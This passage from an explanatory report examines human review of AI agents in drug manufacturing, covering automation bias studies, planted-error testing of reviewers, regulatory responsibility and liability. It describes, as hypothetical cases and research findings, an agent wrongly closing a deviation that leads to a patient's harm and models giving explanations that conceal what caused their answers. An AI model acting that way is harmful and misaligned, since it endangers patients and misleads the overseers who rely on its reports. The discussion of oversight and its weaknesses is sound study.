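The new tests have to include whatever changed, such as packaging reports or the new powder. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the firm has a new agent and must start counting clean runs again. At 200 deviations a week, the firm can collect the 299 cases needed to rule out a 1% violation rate in about a week and a half. During that time, people do the triage and the agent's proposals have no effect.

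The firm also has to decide what rate of reviewer disagreement counts as normal from then on. That rate should come from the new validation tests, and if it is higher than before, someone has to approve the increase through change control. If the firm used the most recent months instead, and reviewers were disagreeing with 6% of ratings by then, 6% would become the chart's new centre line. The distillation agent made the same mistake when it took the disturbed column's purity as its new target.

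## When human review is a real safeguard

Several safeguards described so far hand the case to a person. For example, the triage agent alerts a reviewer when it proposes a critical severity, and staff take over its work after a drift alarm. Whether this prevents harm depends on when the person sees the case, what they know about it, and what they can still change.

### Three kinds of oversight

"Human in the loop" means that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. People sometimes also use the term for two looser arrangements.

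| Arrangement | With the triage agent | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A severity counts only after a reviewer confirms it | Any error the reviewer notices |
| Supervision with power to intervene | Severities take effect at once, but a supervisor can cancel them or pause the agent | Errors the supervisor notices before they do damage |
| Sampling after the fact | An expert re-rates 50 of last month's 1,000 deviations | Repeats of an error, but rarely the first one |

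Supervision works only if the supervisor can correct an error before it causes harm. If the plant closes minor deviations at the end of the week, a supervisor has days to find one with the wrong severity rating. If an agent overheats a dryer, the supervisor may have only minutes to intervene.

Sampling finds few individual errors. If an expert re-rates 5% of cases and notices 80% of the mistakes in them, the firm finds 4% of all mistakes. That is enough to estimate the error rate, but it protects very few batches.

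Even "human in the loop", the strictest arrangement, guarantees little. Drapeau calls the term a description of topology, meaning that it places a person in the workflow without specifying what that person controls.

### The reviewer in draft Annex 22

The EU's draft Annex 22 allows generative AI in non-critical GMP work but requires qualified staff to take responsibility for its outputs. The text published by PIC/S calls this human-in-the-loop but does not explicitly require anyone to read each output. A manager responsible for 1,000 summaries a month could argue that checking a sample of 50 is enough.

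Two other clauses set stricter requirements for models within the annex's scope that a firm has tested less because a person makes the final decision. The firm must monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". It must also keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk and the amount of testing, it may have to check every output under a written procedure.

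For generative AI, the draft says only that firms may consider its principles where applicable. *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, an explanation from the GMP training organisation ECA, says both clauses also apply to generative AI, which is stricter than the draft.

Monitoring the reviewer is a good idea even if the final annex doesn't require it. Plants already use sets of vials with known defects to test people who inspect vials by eye. A firm could test people who review severities in much the same way.

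### Information, authority and time

Burugupalli and colleagues say oversight is effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm. Drapeau gives the example of an agent that searches ten years of deviations, returns five and misses a sixth relevant one. A reviewer who sees only those five can have the authority and time to act but still fail because they lack information.

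Suppose the agent is investigating the heavy tablets. The reviewer's screen shows five deviations. In each one, a worn part let too much powder into the die (the cavity that shapes the tablet), and replacing the part solved the problem. The agent proposes replacing the part.

In the sixth deviation, from four years ago, staff replaced the same part, but the tablets were heavy again a week later. The real cause was a denser lot of powder, which makes heavier tablets because a press fills each die by volume. The operator had written "overfilled compacts", and the agent's search did not connect this phrase with heavy tablets.

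The reviewer opens all five records and checks every date, part number and quotation. They are all correct, so she approves the proposal. The plant replaces the part, and the next tablets from the dense powder are heavy too.

She had the authority to reject the proposal and an hour to check it before maintenance staff touched the press. But she lacked information. She had five records, and nothing on her screen suggested that a sixth existed, so another hour with those five would not have helped.

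The other two conditions can also fail. Review comes too late if the agent has already assigned the work and the part is in the press. A reviewer who can correct the wording but not order a new search has too little authority. Asking for approval earlier only partly solves the problem, because someone who approves a search plan has little control over which records the agent later selects.

Reviewers can also run out of time when there is too much to read. BioCentury's opinion piece *The war of the Claudes is coming* points out that AI can draft a 90-page document in the time it takes to drink a coffee, and argues that nobody can truly review it that fast. At two minutes a page, the review would take three hours.

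Burugupalli and colleagues recommend testing whether people can still see and challenge a failure at the point where they are supposed to intervene. For the deviation agent, a firm could take 20 closed cases, remove one important record from each set of search results, and count how many reviewers notice the gap.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, as with the sixth deviation.

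Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output.

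The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations given to half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

The trial shows that a short course does not fully protect people against bad AI advice, but the trial probably overstates the harm such advice does. It had no group without AI, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect how much good advice helped the other doctors.

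In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured the harm more directly by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led experts to change a correct initial judgement about 7% of the time. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent, and more experienced experts relied less on the AI. Overall, the experts did better with the AI than without it.

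The design of a review form also affects whether people correct the AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI's labels were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. Quality software often creates the same imbalance. If a reviewer can confirm a severity rating with one click but must write a justification to change it, the firm is encouraging her to agree. Requiring a short reason for either choice would make the effort more equal.

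*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

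*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not tested specialists on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did recruited online workers with no stake in the result. A quality reviewer who knows the product and signs her own name may therefore be harder to mislead than most research subjects. But the pathologists were also specialists doing a familiar task, so a firm should still expect reviewers to abandon some correct judgements when given wrong advice.

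### Why rare errors get through

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a classic visual search study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

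One reason people miss rare targets may be that their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Reading a deviation is different from scanning an image, and none of these experiments measured how rarity affects the review of quality records. But in an interview with O'Connell in *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, drug-industry consultant Brice Dreamer of Eliquent Life Sciences describes a similar problem. Dreamer warns that when tools are right 99% of the time, the remaining 1% can become more of a problem because users have become too trusting, and recommends watching for a sudden drop in review time.

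Studies of written records show that reviewers' success depends heavily on the kind of error. *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such errors are common and often look wrong on the page. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint and dressing that the patient never received, and five of six doctors removed the passage, while the least experienced left it in.

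Reviewers do much worse on subtler errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in clinical notes. It also cites a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions.

The nearest figure from the drug industry comes from the founders of AITHENA, a vendor. At a session reported in Reuters Events' *From constraint to capability*, they said that people who review promotional material for medicines caught as few as 37% of errors on their worst days. AITHENA has an interest in a low number, but 37% is within the range of the medical results.

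### Fewer errors with weaker review

A firm may therefore have to choose between an agent whose errors people often catch and a better agent whose errors they mostly miss. Suppose each agent handles 10,000 records and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each record.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Errors made | 50 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 70% | 30% |
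| Errors caught | 35 | 3 |
| **Errors that pass** | **15** | **7** |
| Hours of review per error caught | 48 | 556 |

Review has become much weaker, but the number of errors that pass has fallen by more than half. Even without review, the newer agent would let through ten errors, fewer than the older agent lets through with good review.

This is acceptable if the errors are similar in kind and the firm can easily undo them. A deviation sent to the wrong queue is delayed by about a day, and seven such delays are better than 15.

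The newer agent becomes the worse choice if its errors are more than about twice as harmful on average (15/7 = 2.1). This could easily happen, because an upgrade may remove the simple mistakes and leave the difficult ones. Suppose five of each agent's errors are critical deviations rated as minor. If reviewers catch these at the same rate as other errors, an average of 1.5 critical errors pass with the older agent and 3.5 with the newer one. For a plant that fills injections, the newer agent's result is worse, even though fewer errors pass in total.

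Higher volume can also outweigh a lower error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI-assisted development triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. In the drug example, the newer agent would let through more errors than the older one once it handled more than about 21,400 records.

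Fewer errors in total do not justify weak review either. If reviewers caught 70% of the newer agent's errors, three would pass instead of seven. Whether catching those four additional errors is worth the effort depends on how they could harm a patient.

The calculation also assumes that the firm knows how many errors its reviewers miss. In practice, it sees only the three they catch and could mistake these for nearly all the errors.

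### Planted errors

The firm can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some among the real cases. If they catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 60% and 78%.

Airports already do something like this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries require screening systems to project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners get immediate feedback, and in the US, those whose monthly results are too low must do more training.

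Planted targets can also make people more vigilant. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare.

The benefit depended on how similar the practice targets were to the real ones. When the students had to look for both Ts and Os, practice on one letter did little to help them find the other. A firm that plants only wrong dates should not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing missing records.

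Planting also affects the measurement. With 100 planted errors among the newer agent's 10,000 records, reviewers face 110 errors instead of ten. If the extra errors make them more alert, the measured catch rate will apply only while the planting continues.

In a GMP system, the firm must keep false data out of the official record. It could plant errors only in the agent's proposals, never in the operator's report. The software could then reveal and replace each planted error as soon as the reviewer has decided, before anything takes effect.

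Some simpler remedies have worked poorly in visual search. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which making people wait before answering did not eliminate the problem, and showing them which areas they had not yet looked at did not help. Having two people search gave mixed results. A quality system that makes reviewers wait 30 seconds before they can click "approve" may therefore achieve little.

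### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can also read the operator's report and enter her own severity rating before seeing the agent's. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that this order reduces over-reliance. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer can make over-reliance worse, unless checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone.

The remedy is incomplete. The experts in Rosbach's study had also judged every image alone, two weeks before seeing the advice, and they still changed some correct answers when the advice was wrong. The firm should keep the reviewer's first severity rating on record and send disagreements to a second person.

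In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They agreed less with a planted error than with a correct output 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). People can thus notice that something is wrong without being sure what to do about it, which is another reason to have a clear procedure for handling disagreements.

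A warning signal can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

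*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that letting the AI abstain lessened the harm to clinicians' decisions but also increased false negatives. In deviation triage, a false negative could be a critical deviation that someone treats as minor.

None of these methods would have revealed the sixth deviation unless the reviewer, or one of the other models, had run a separate search.

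### Showing what the agent left out

Showing the reviewer which records the agent found and rejected helps when evidence is missing because the agent judged a record wrongly. It would not have revealed the sixth deviation, which the agent's search never found.

A database query would have listed every deviation on that press by equipment number, whatever words the operators used. If there had been 60 in ten years, the reviewer could have spent a minute on each and marked it as relevant or not.

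Tests on AI reviewers provide some evidence for this. Fox and colleagues removed facts from clinical notes and asked language models to compare each note with the transcript of the consultation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight versions of the check scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the question did not solve the problem.

The software detected more incomplete notes when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This method found 24.6% of incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones, while the best ordinary check found 8.3% and wrongly flagged 6.5%. The new method still missed about three-quarters of the incomplete notes, and nobody has tested whether a list helps human reviewers as much.

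Adding more AI reviewers has a similar limit. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

### Concentrating on steps that are hard to undo

Reviewers can also spend most of their time on work where a mistake would be hard to reverse. For reports of side effects, Cognizant's *Patient safety and AI* (2026) recommends that people check only a sample of the simple, non-serious cases but fully review anything fatal or life-threatening. This is a consultancy's advice, and the paper gives no results to support it.

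In a plant, the steps that are hard to reverse include releasing a batch, altering equipment and closing a deviation that nobody will reopen. Suppose 500 of 10,000 records lead to such a step. Reviewing each of those for an hour and a random 5% of the rest for ten minutes each takes about 579 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 for ten minutes each takes 1,667 hours.

The firm should not use the agent's own severity rating to choose the 500. If it did, a critical deviation that the agent had wrongly rated as minor would get the lightest review. Facts from the database, such as the product type and whether the batch has shipped, are a safer basis.

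A simulation of errors in US food-assistance payments suggests that the random sample matters too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated an AI that flagged 60% of the errors it could detect. The number of jurisdictions that met the target for payment errors was 17 when people reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 when they also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, adding ordinary reviews raised the number from 21 to 27, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error.

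### The case against reviewing everything

In the Purolea letter, FDA demanded that the quality unit review and clear any output from an AI agent. Critics of such a rule can argue that a firm saves little if people repeat the agent's work, while skimming it adds little safety and may give everyone false confidence.

National Law Review asks how much review the rule requires, and raises the possibility of a standard that would let a firm review less as it showed a tool was more reliable. Without a clear answer, quality staff have little reason to review less, because they could be held responsible for a violation.

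For the newer agent, the calculation gives 556 hours of review for each error caught, which supports the critics. That is a waste if the error is a misdirected record, but well justified if it would have sent a contaminated injection to patients. Full review also produces disagreements that a firm can use to detect drift, although blind ratings of a sample can partly replace them.

Showing that an agent is reliable enough is harder. Before launch, a firm can realistically demonstrate an error rate of around 1%, but it can show far less about how the agent handles rare critical cases. It would therefore have to reduce review gradually, using results from planted errors and random samples in actual use.

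Under FDA's present wording, a US firm must clear every output, but it may be able to vary how closely it reviews each one. In the last example, 9,025 records fall outside both the hard-to-undo group and the random sample. Spending one minute on each would bring the total review time to about 730 hours, less than half the time for a uniform review. FDA has not said whether a one-minute check counts as review. A firm that relies on such checks should at least plant errors to measure what its reviewers can catch in a minute.

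## Who is responsible when an agent acts

Suppose a reviewer approves an agent's output after a one-minute check, and the output turns out to be wrong. Whether the agent, the reviewer or the firm was responsible depends on which of at least four meanings of "responsible" is used.

| Meaning | Question | With the heavy tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Who or what carried it out? | The agent searched the records and drafted the CAPA |
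| Authority to decide | Whose approval makes the result official? | The quality unit, which approves or rejects the batch |
| Answerability | Who has to explain a violation to the regulator and correct it? | The firm and, for an EU batch certificate, the Qualified Person |
| Liability | Who has to compensate an injured patient? | Usually the company that made the tablets |

An agent may do nearly all the work of an investigation, but authority, accountability and liability stay with people and companies, because an agent cannot lose a licence, face an inspector or pay compensation. GMP determines who has authority and who answers to the regulator, and civil law determines who pays compensation.

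### The quality unit and the Qualified Person

In the United States, eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives the quality unit the power to approve or reject materials, procedures and drugs. The unit must also have the authority to review production records and make sure that staff have fully investigated any errors. It also decides whether to accept drugs that another company makes under contract. An agent can prepare these decisions, but the rule leaves them to the unit.

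The EU splits responsibility between a company and a person. Under Annex 16, the marketing authorisation holder (the company licensed to sell the medicine) is ultimately responsible for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime. The Qualified Person is responsible for each batch and must personally ensure that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the firm has met any extra national duties, and that the certification is recorded in a register.

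The European Commission lists 21 further points that the Qualified Person may delegate to trained personnel or third parties. For example, records must be complete, processes must still be validated, every change must have been evaluated, and investigations must have gone far enough to support certification. She may rely on the firm's quality system, but she needs "on-going assurance" that her reliance is well founded.

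A firm that uses an agent for these checks is asking the Qualified Person to rely on it as part of the quality system, because an agent is neither trained personnel nor a third party in the ordinary sense. To rely on it properly, she would need current evidence about the agent, such as its error rate in blind samples and any recent drift alarms.

### Company officers

US law can also hold individual managers responsible. In 1971, FDA inspectors found signs of rats and mice in a Baltimore warehouse of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The government prosecuted both the chain and its president, John Park, under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". A jury convicted him, and the court fined him $50 on each of five counts. An appeals court reversed the conviction, but the U.S. Supreme Court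 reinstated it in *United States v. Park* (1975).

Under this ruling, prosecutors must show that an officer had the responsibility and authority to prevent a violation, or to correct it promptly, and failed to do so. They need not show that he took part in the violation or knew about it. An officer can argue that he was powerless, because the Act does not require what is "objectively impossible". Park's position was weak because FDA had written to him in 1970 about similar conditions in Philadelphia, where largely the same people were in charge of sanitation. He therefore had reason to know that his system of delegation was failing.

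Park's case concerned food, but the U.S. Supreme Court had already applied this approach to drugs in *Dotterweich* (1943), where a company had shipped adulterated and misbranded medicines. Delegating to an agent is unlikely to be a better defence than delegating to dependable subordinates. A vice-president who receives three drift alarms and leaves the agent running is in much the same position as Park after the Philadelphia letter.

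Prosecutions of this kind are rare. A misdemeanour under the Act requires no intent, while a felony can require intent to defraud or mislead, as the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2025) explains. In 2020 a court sentenced the former chief executive of the drug company Indivior to six months in prison for a misdemeanour, according to Ropes & Gray (2020), but his case was about marketing.

Johnson's *United States v. Winslow* cites the Magellan Diagnostics case as a sign that the government still relies on the Park ruling. Magellan had concealed a malfunction that made its devices report falsely low blood lead levels, and three of its executives pleaded guilty to felonies in March 2025. The case involved concealment and false statements, so it is poor evidence of how prosecutors would treat an honest mistake.

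Federal policy has since moved further away from punishing honest mistakes. A 2025 executive order prioritises prosecuting people who knowingly break rules and cause significant harm, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls offences that need no proof of bad intent "generally disfavored". In May 2026 the US health department, HHS (2026), counted seven such offences among FDA's 14 criminal regulatory offences and said it would look for alternatives where appropriate. The Park ruling still stands, but for now an officer faces much greater legal risk for hiding an agent's failures than for overlooking them.

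### The Purolea letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, let AI agents write its specifications, procedures and master production records. When FDA inspected it in October 2025, the firm said it used the agents to help it comply with FDA rules.

FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2 April 2026) treats Purolea's AI-generated texts as ordinary GMP documents, which the quality unit has to approve or reject whoever or whatever wrote them. Purolea had failed to check that they were accurate and compliant, which FDA cited as a violation of § 211.22(c).

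Purolea had also distributed drugs without validating its manufacturing process, and said its AI agent "never told" it about the requirement. FDA called this reply an example of over-reliance on AI. In its letter, FDA holds the firm responsible and makes no demands of whoever built the agent.

Purolea had stopped making drugs, but FDA said that if the firm resumes and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an agent. FDA also asked for a list of the discontinued drugs, an explanation of how the firm would verify those still on the market, and notice before any restart. It advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation.

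A reviewer who checked every output would have caught errors in the documents the agent wrote, but might not have noticed the missing validation, because there was no document to review. To notice it, the reviewer would have had to know the rules without relying on the agent.

The letter is a limited precedent for agents. Investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the plant. The firm had released products without testing them for microbes, tested its ingredients inadequately and sold unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes. FDA would have had ample grounds for a warning letter even if Purolea had never used AI. The agents also only drafted documents and did not control machines, close deviations or release batches.

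A warning letter is addressed to one firm and is not a regulation. The sentence about clearing every output is a condition for Purolea's restart, but it is based on rules that apply to every US drug maker, and a senior FDA official has said much the same in general terms. The letter is strong evidence that AI-written GMP documents need the same approval as any others, and that a firm cannot excuse a violation by blaming its agent for an omission. It is much weaker evidence of how FDA would treat a well-run plant whose agent took a wrong action within approved limits.

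### A wrongly closed deviation

Suppose a company sells a blood thinner in the EU, and a contract manufacturer presses the tablets. For twenty minutes the tablets come out 15% too heavy, and an operator reports it. The contractor's AI agent mistakes the report for a duplicate of one from the day before and closes it, so nobody sets the heavy tablets aside. The laboratory's sample contains none of them. The company's Qualified Person sees no open deviations and certifies the batch. A patient takes the heavy tablets for a month and is hospitalized with internal bleeding.

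Three days before the agent's mistake, the supplier of its language model had changed the model without telling anyone.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that in cases like this there may be nobody who can fairly take responsibility:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can foresee and control it to a sufficient degree.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully foresee or control what it will do.
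3. So for some of the harm these machines cause, nobody is responsible.

Matthias wrote mainly about machines that keep learning while in use. The contractor's model stays fixed between updates, but its developers can't predict how it will treat each report either, so his argument still partly applies.

Its weak point is its account of what a person has to foresee to be responsible. Nobody at the contractor could have predicted that the agent would close this particular report, but the contractor knew that language models misjudge some records and that suppliers change hosted models. It still chose to let the agent close deviations, and it had full control over that choice. Similarly, under the Park ruling, an officer's liability depends on whether he could have prevented the violation, not on whether he could have predicted it.

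Matthias's argument is stronger if the contractor took every reasonable precaution. It might have tested the agent on 300 recent deviations, rerun fixed cases every week, had experts check a sample of closures, and had a contract that required notice of model changes. If the mistake happened between weekly tests, perhaps nobody at the contractor deserves blame for it.

Even so, the contractor must explain the error to inspectors and correct it, and the patient can still seek compensation. Daniel Tigard similarly argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people hold each other responsible in several ways, and one can fail while others still work. A defender of Matthias could answer that compensation without fault is only insurance. That is a fair description of the compensation, but being answerable under GMP also means finding the cause and changing the system, which insurance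 does not do.

Madeleine Clare Elish raised the opposite worry in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can likewise absorb the blame, even with little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and its makers. In drug manufacturing, the obvious candidate is the Qualified Person, whose name is on the certificate.

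**The company that sells the drug** has ultimate responsibility for it under Annex 16, even if it hires a contractor. In the Purolea letter, FDA likewise calls contractors "extensions of the manufacturer" and holds the drug's owner responsible for quality regardless of any agreement with them. How much blame the company deserves depends on what it knew. If it never asked how the contractor handled deviations, it supervised the contractor badly. If the contractor concealed the agent during an audit, the company is less to blame because it was deceived, but it still has to answer to the regulator.

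**The Qualified Person** answers for the certificate in every version of the case, but she is not always to blame. If nobody had told her that software could close deviations, she had the authority to refuse certification but no reason to use it, because her screen looked the same as when people closed them. Blaming her alone would then be what Elish warned about. If she had known about the agent for a year and never asked for evidence that it worked, she still could not have spotted this mistake, but she had failed to get the assurance that Annex 16 requires.

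A Qualified Person falls in between if she asked for evidence and received a good validation report that predated the model change. She did most of what anyone could expect. The firm could have protected her and the patient by giving her a list of every deviation on the batch that software had closed. Under Annex 16, she should know about any deviation that could affect compliance, but a screen that shows only open deviations leaves out the ones software has closed.

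**The contract manufacturer** ran the agent and had the most control over it. Either someone at the contractor had approved the agent's permission to close deviations, or the contractor's access controls had failed. The contractor also chose a hosted model that could change between its weekly tests.

If the contractor's site is in the EU, it needs its own Qualified Person, who must at least confirm that the site's work followed GMP and the written agreement. That person and the Qualified Person who certifies the batch may share responsibility for it, but both sides must agree in writing who assesses the effect of deviations. If they name the contractor's Qualified Person, it makes more sense to question that person about the closed report than the one who certified the batch.

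**The model supplier** has no assigned role in the GMP rules described here. Its obligations to the contractor depend mainly on their contract. If the supplier had promised 30 days' notice of any change, it broke that promise, but if the contract allowed changes at any time, the contractor had accepted the risk.

The timing of the change is also weak evidence that it caused the mistake. To test this, the contractor could give each version of the model the same report 20 times. If the old version never closes it and the new one closes it 14 times, the change probably caused the mistake. If the old version closes it 13 times, the fault was already there when the contractor approved the agent, and validation missed it. The contractor can make this comparison only while the old version is available.

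Under these findings, more than one party can be fully responsible for the same event. The supplier may owe the contractor damages for the full cost of the mistake, while the contractor remains fully answerable to inspectors.

### What the records have to show

The firm cannot settle most of these questions from a record that contains only "closed as duplicate". It needs decision provenance, a record of the inputs, steps and actions that led to a decision, with enough detail to reconstruct that decision.

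GMP systems already have two parts of this. An audit trail is an automatic, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted an entry. An electronic signature links a person to a decision, and US rules require it to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. For the wrongly closed deviation, an ordinary audit trail would show which account closed it and when, but not which model was using the account or what input it had received.

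| Question | Record that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did a person or the agent close the deviation? | An audit trail in which the agent has its own account |
| Was the agent allowed to? | The permissions in force at the time, and who approved them |
| What information did it have? | Saved copies of its instructions, search results and tool responses |
| Which version of the agent was it? | The model name and version, hosting service, prompt version and settings |
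| Had the model changed? | Dated results from fixed test cases, and any notices from the supplier |
| What did the Qualified Person see? | A copy of the release summary as it appeared on her screen |
| What did she sign for? | An electronic signature with its meaning |

A validation record that names the model but not the hosting service does not identify what the firm tested. In Suzuki's repeatability tests, the passages that one version of Claude Haiku 4.5 cited as evidence varied on 11 of 70 requests through Anthropic's own service, but on only one through Amazon's with the same settings. A firm that runs a model on its own hardware should also record the type of processor and the server settings.

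The firm also has to keep these records for a long time. Annex 16 requires the register of certifications to remain available to the authorities for at least five years. A supplier may withdraw a model much sooner, and the saved inputs and outputs are then the best evidence left.

### A pressure drop on a filling line

In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose an open standard for recording work that people and agents do together. All three work at the software company Brightbeam AI. One of their examples is a production line that fills containers with sterile medicine inside an isolator, a sealed enclosure whose air pressure helps keep contamination out.

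At 03:14, an agent monitoring the equipment detects that the pressure difference has fallen to 8.2 millibars, below the minimum of 10. The drop lasts six minutes. The agent opens a deviation review with the sensor ID, the time window, the lowest reading, the limit and the relevant procedures. Eight hours later, after an investigation, the Qualified Person signs the batch release. She records the cause as a brief ventilation imbalance, states that the product was not affected, and cites a CAPA to adjust the ventilation.

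When an inspector asks about the batch months later, the firm retrieves the history with a single query. Shahid and colleagues point out that today the same facts would be spread over the sensor database, the quality system, a note on the shift's management board, and the batch record.

The log is also hard to alter unnoticed. Each entry can contain a hash, a short code that software calculates from the content of the previous entry. If someone later changes 8.2 to 10.2, the changed entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, so stricter versions add digital signatures and register entries with an outside service.

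This would clearly improve on scattered records, but the example has gaps. The release entry, as printed, has no explicit link to the original alert or to an investigation report. The log would prove that the Qualified Person had signed and what she wrote, but not that the product was unaffected. The log lists the agent as version 2.4, a label that could stay the same if a supplier changed the underlying model.

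Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol cannot detect a person who approves something without reading it or an agent that invents a citation. They leave it to firms and regulators to decide whether the log satisfies GMP rules. The protocol is still a draft, and its filling-line example does not come from a working plant.

### Why an agent's explanation is not proof

The reason an agent logs for a decision may not be what caused it. Suppose the agent logged "same press and same symptom as yesterday's report" as its reason for closing the deviation wrongly. It may instead have closed the deviation because the previous ten reports in its input were all duplicates.

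Turpin and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but a written explanation alone still doesn't show what caused an answer.

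A model's explanation can support its answer without showing why the model gave that answer. In Suzuki's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 answered the blood glucose question differently from run to run. The run that ended in "Satisfied" cited studies with ten meters, while the run that ended in "Not satisfied" cited different studies from the same document, with five meters and too few measurements. Neither explanation shows why the model relied on those studies and not the others.

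The contractor can test this better by removing yesterday's report and running the case again several times. If the agent still closes the new report in most runs, yesterday's report was probably not the main cause. The agent's explanation is still worth keeping, because anyone judging the reviewer needs to know what she read before she approved the result.

### Who compensates the patient

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025). It covers products that companies put on the market after that date, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. The patient has to show that the tablets were defective and that the defect caused the bleeding, but not that anyone was at fault. It therefore makes little difference to a claim against the drug company whether a person or an agent closed the deviation.

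The patient has probably swallowed the tablets that would have served as evidence. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a court should be able to find a product defective without proof about the individual item if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. But only the tablets made during twenty minutes of this batch were bad, so the company may dispute whether the patient's tablets were among them.

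Several companies may be liable. The patient can claim against the company whose name is on the package. The directive also covers any manufacturer involved in production whose product or component was defective, which could include the contractor. In some member states, patients can also use a special national liability system for medicines, which the directive leaves in place.

A claim against the model supplier would be harder. The directive treats software as a product, even when customers use it through the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. According to the European Parliament's summary, the maker of a component is liable if the component was part of a product or connected to it and caused the product's defect. A deviation agent is not part of a tablet, so the patient would probably have to argue that the software was itself a defective product and that its defect caused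 the injury. The supplier could reply that the complaint is really about incorrect information, which the directive does not count as a product.

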